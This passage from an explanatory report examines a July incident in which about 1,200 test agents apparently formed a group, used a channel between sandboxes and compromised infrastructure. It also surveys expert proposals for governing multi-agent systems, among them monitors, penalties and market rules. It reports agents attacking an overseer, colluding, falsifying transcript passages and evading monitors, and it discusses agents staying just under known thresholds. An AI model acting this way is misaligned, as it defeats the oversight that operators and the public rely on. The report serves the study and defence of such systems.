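OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company made the claim after it knew what to look for, and its staff might have responded to an alert in July as slowly as they did to the sightings in May. A new test provides stronger evidence. The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, which OpenAI had left out of the July tests. But this result comes from one benchmark, and even a rare behaviour matters among 1,200 agents, as with faults in robot swarms.

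#### What one incident can establish

The incident shows that agents from separate tests can form a large working group without anyone telling them to, but not how often this happens. About 1,200 agents joined out of tens of thousands, but the rest are a poor comparison group because many had solvable tasks or may never have come across the messages. METR's set of about 1,300 transcripts covers only agents that used the board. Finding out whether impossible tasks, multi-agent training or the missing safeguards mattered most would require a securely contained rerun that changes one of them at a time. Anthropic's multi-agent experiments varied models and prompts in roughly this way, but on different tasks.

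Outsiders also depend on the company for the records. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained small passages that the agents themselves had falsified.

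METR did not check OpenAI's own account, and its work did not cover the earlier training runs or the planned fixes. It has since called for deeper independent investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's fixes address the causes, and could take weeks or months.

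## What experts advise operators to do

A thorough investigation of an incident like the one in July can take months, and operators have to decide how to run their agents in the meantime. They can ask experts, who know of many failures that a given operator hasn't encountered yet. But their advice is weaker evidence than a test, because a remedy can sound sensible and still fail, as the written ban on collusion did.

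Four documents advise operators at length. Hammond and colleagues are 44 researchers from universities, AI companies and non-profits. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) comes from five researchers at Google DeepMind. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026) comes from researchers at the research group Icaro Lab and at universities in Italy and the Netherlands. Reid and colleagues are five researchers at Australia's Gradient Institute. The Australian government funded their August 2026 framework but doesn't guarantee its accuracy.

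Agreement among the four groups counts for less than it seems to, because the groups are not independent. Two of the five DeepMind researchers, Matija Franklin and Sébastien Krier, are also among Hammond's co-authors, and Pierucci and colleagues present their proposal as an answer to the DeepMind paper. Hammond and colleagues also warn that authorship doesn't mean endorsing every claim, so readers can't assume that all 44 authors support each recommendation.

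### Testing agents together

Hammond and colleagues list three kinds of failure (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors that can lead to any of them. The examples in the table are simple illustrations.

| Risk factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Two agents miss a deal because each hides its real limit |
| Network effects | One new connection spreads an error to the whole group |
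| Selection pressures | Users keep choosing the most ruthless bargainers, so developers build more of them |
| Destabilising dynamics | Trading programs react to one another's sales and drive the price down |
| Commitment and trust | Two agents can't cooperate because neither can prove it will keep its word |
| Emergent agency | Agents that each do one harmless step carry out an attack between them |
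| Multi-agent security | A hostile agent joins a group and breaks up its cooperation |

Much of their advice is for researchers and governments. For an operator, the most important advice is to test agents in groups, because a model that passes a safety test alone may help other agents do something dangerous. They also recommend giving agents traceable identities, making their actions reversible, and recording which tools and models they share, since agents that depend on the same component can fail together. They suggest it may be better not to deploy agents at all where the owners' interests clash badly.

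They cite research on some particular measures, such as a 2022 study suggesting that reducing the smallest price change a market permits may weaken algorithms' incentive to collude. However, the three case studies in their appendix demonstrate failures, such as agents attacking their overseer unprompted, but no remedies. They also call for studies of how well tests match real deployments, which an operator would need before relying on a good test result.

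### A market with several layers of protection

Tomašev and colleagues worry that many limited agents could trade skills until the group can do anything a person routinely does, even though no single agent can. They call this "patchwork AGI" (artificial general intelligence). There might be no clear moment when it arrives, so they advise operators to watch for groups that regularly solve tasks none of their members could solve alone.

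Their main proposal is to have agents trade in a controlled market with few, closely monitored connections to the outside world. It builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which contrasts designed markets with those that emerge on their own. The layers of protection are the market's rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation.

One proposed rule charges agents a fee for cluttering a shared database. If 95 percent of the text an agent adds duplicates existing entries, the agent pays a high fee, because the duplicates make searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. An agent that adds something new pays little. This is the same idea as the charge for the shared server, but the harm is harder to measure. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that duplication is sometimes useful, so the operator would need a way to estimate what information is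 worth for each kind of task.

Another rule would make agents pay a deposit before they take on risky work, and forfeit it if they misbehave. If an agent can gain $500 by cheating and the operator catches one cheat in four, the deposit has to exceed $2,000 to make cheating unprofitable. A deposit that large might exclude small but honest participants.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that several layers of safeguards protect better than one only if they don't all fail together. If each of four layers misses one dangerous event in ten, and the misses are unrelated, one dangerous event in 10,000 gets past all four. If all four share the same blind spot, one in ten does. The layers could share a blind spot if the monitors and judges ran on the same model as the agents they check.

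The paper doesn't report a trial of the whole system, and says many of the measures are "yet to be fully developed in practice". Some, such as trading halts, have been used elsewhere with mixed results.

### Whether to publish the rules

Pierucci and colleagues advise operators to attach a consequence to every important rule, as the institution in the market-division experiment did. They propose a public "governance graph" that shows the standings an agent can have, such as warned or suspended, and the behaviour that moves it from one to another. The program that applies the graph to agents uses only their behaviour, so the same graph can govern agents of very different designs.

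As with the fines in that experiment, the expected penalty has to outweigh the gain from breaking a rule. The agent must also have something to lose. In the July incident, according to War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, some agents took risks they understood could end their runs, and one reasoned that its utility might already be near zero. A threat of suspension would probably not have deterred that agent.

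Pierucci and colleagues caution that governing a whole population of agents with one set of rules transfers the problem of alignment from the design of agents to the design of institutions. Designing the institution is also a large problem. Four standings allow 16 possible links, counting links from a standing to itself, and so 65,536 possible patterns of links. The designer then has to choose the triggers, penalties and routes to recovery. A map with four standings needs at least eighteen settings. A map with two needs only about three and is easy to audit, but it gives a minor pricing anomaly the same penalty as a cartel.

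Of the four documents, only this one points to a direct test of its main proposal. That test, the market-division experiment, supports the proposal, but it was run by a team that overlaps with this document's and covers one market with two firms.

The two proposals conflict over secrecy. Pierucci and colleagues want agents and auditors to be able to read every rule and penalty in advance. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the exact triggers, because capable agents will learn to stay just below any limit they know. A penalty can't deter an agent that doesn't know what triggers it, but a published threshold shows agents how much they can do without being penalized. An operator could publish what it forbids and what the penalties are, and keep secret which transactions it will examine, as many tax authorities do. This wouldn't remove every loophole, and outsiders would find it harder to check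 that the operator treats agents fairly.

### The case for working on the environment

The larger disagreement is over whether operators should rely mainly on the environment or on the agents. Ben Bariach and Harry Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine Noema, argue for the environment with a story about a hundred fishing boats. A radio message warns the boats of whales ahead. Ninety turn back, and the other ten carry on and return with a full catch. Nobody punishes the ten, so fewer boats may turn back next time.

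The same thing could happen to well-behaved agents in a market that rewards badly behaved ones. Suppose one agent in ten ignores warnings and earns more as a result. If users prefer agents that earn more, and the ratio of these agents to careful ones therefore grows by 20 percent each season, they would be the majority after thirteen seasons, even if no agent changed its behaviour. A reliable fine could prevent this, but better training of the careful agents wouldn't.

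Hammond and colleagues add that agents can do great harm even if each is faithful to its owner and the owners want nearly the same thing. For example, in a game that the economist Kaushik Basu published in 1994, two agents each name a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100, and both owners receive the lower number. The agent that named less also earns its owner a $2 bonus, and the other owner loses $2. If both agents say 100, each owner gets $100. But an agent that expects the other to say 100 can get its owner $101 by saying 99. The same incentive to go lower exists at every number above 2, so the only equilibrium is for both to say 2.

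The owners' payments never differ by more than $4, yet each ends up with $2 instead of $100. If the maximum were a million dollars, each would lose nearly all of it. People who play this game usually name much higher numbers when the bonus is small, so the equilibrium shows a risk rather than predicting what players will do. An operator could remove the temptation to undercut by abolishing the bonus.

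In the workshop position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues make a similar argument about agents that share limited resources.

The main reply is that somebody has to foresee what the rules must cover and then enforce them. In July, OpenAI controlled the whole environment and still overlooked a channel between its sandboxes. Agents that cared about the two owners' combined payment could also have solved Basu's game. Neither would go from 100 to 99, because that lowers the total from $200 to $198. But such an agent would sometimes give up money its owner could have had, and many customers might not buy one.

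### The case for aligning each agent

Tomašev and colleagues give priority to the market, but they also say that every agent in it must be individually aligned. One good reason is that monitors miss some harmful behavior. Suppose agents make a million transactions a day, 1 percent of them harmful, and a monitor catches 99 percent of the harmful ones. It misses 100 a day. If better training reduces the harmful share to 0.01 percent, the same monitor misses one a day.

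A stronger argument is that the institution itself may consist of AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose AI judges to decide whether an agent has fulfilled a contract, because ordinary software can't assess complicated work. Hammond and colleagues point out that such oversight fails if the overseer colludes with the agents it oversees, and that very few studies have examined how well these schemes resist collusion. An operator could add a second judge to watch the first, but the operator would eventually have to trust an agent or a person.

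Supporters of environment design can reply that agents that behave well alone may not do so in a group. The conformity experiments showed agents adopting opinions opposed to their own bias, and in July some agents' refusals didn't stop the others. Operators also can't train agents that belong to someone else. These are good reasons not to rely on alignment alone, but alignment is still necessary.

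The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bariach and Law call training safe agents essential and ask for equally serious investment in the environment. Pierucci and colleagues say safety training remains crucial. The two sides still disagree about where additional money or work would do the most good. An experiment could address this by testing better- and worse-trained agents under both stronger and weaker rules. The market-division experiment varied the rules and the instructions, but not how well the models had been trained to behave.

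### How the operator's reach changes the advice

The answer also depends on how much of the system the operator controls, and Reid and colleagues base their framework on this. They advise an organisation to identify which of three tiers each of its systems belongs to, decide whether to deploy the system at all, choose controls the organisation can apply, and recognise the limits of its power. Each tier adds risks to those of the tier before it.

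An operator that owns all the agents, such as an insurer running every agent in its claims department, can use nearly all the advice above. It can test the agents as a group, rewrite their instructions, remove a connection or shut everything down. Shutting down takes preparation because an agent may already have passed work to others. Tomašev and colleagues therefore advise tracking every delegated task, so that stopping one agent also stops the work it started.

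**Several owners under common rules.** If the insurer's agents deal with those of repair shops and hospitals on a shared platform, no participant can retrain or inspect all the others' agents. The owners have to agree on identities, records, penalties and who pays for damage. They also need to stop careful participants from losing business. If safety checks raise the cost of a job from 90 cents to a dollar, buyers who can't tell which agents have been checked will choose the cheaper agent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that buyers would pay extra for, but concede that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance. They also warn that anyone who takes control of the enforcement system could disable it or turn it against others.

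On an open network such as the public internet, the insurer's agents may meet agents whose owners it can't identify, and no authority can impose rules on all of them. Reid and colleagues distinguish between agents whose scope the operator tightly restricts and general-purpose agents that take part in governance with many centres of authority. An insurer could, for instance, let its agent request quotes from unidentified agents but not sign contracts with them. Tighter restrictions make an agent safer but limit what it can do.

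Operators are therefore least able to use environment design in the most dangerous environments. In an open network, an operator depends heavily on its own agents' training, permissions and resistance to manipulation. Several of the ten principles in a companion to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) suit this situation because an operator can apply them to its own agents. They include giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. Only one of the ten is specifically about the stability of groups.

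In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a mixture of the tiers, in which a few platforms govern their own agents tightly and nobody can settle disputes between platforms. Baronchelli, who also worked on the naming-game experiments, recommends dividing powers among different institutions, as markets do. He proposes testing whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to remedy the harm. Current law may not provide such a person, since Hammond and colleagues note that if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, neither may be liable.

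### What operators do in practice

None of this advice establishes what operators do. Reid and colleagues consulted ten named people about industry practice, which helped keep their framework realistic but can't show how common any control is. Even a random sample of ten operators would have about an 11 percent chance of including nobody who used a control that a fifth of operators use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* (2026) draws on a workshop of specialists in policy, industry, ethics and law, so it also provides informed opinion rather than data on practice.

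A sound survey would sample operators from all three tiers and collect evidence such as test records and shutdown drills. Managers who only fill in a questionnaire may describe the controls they planned instead of the ones they use.
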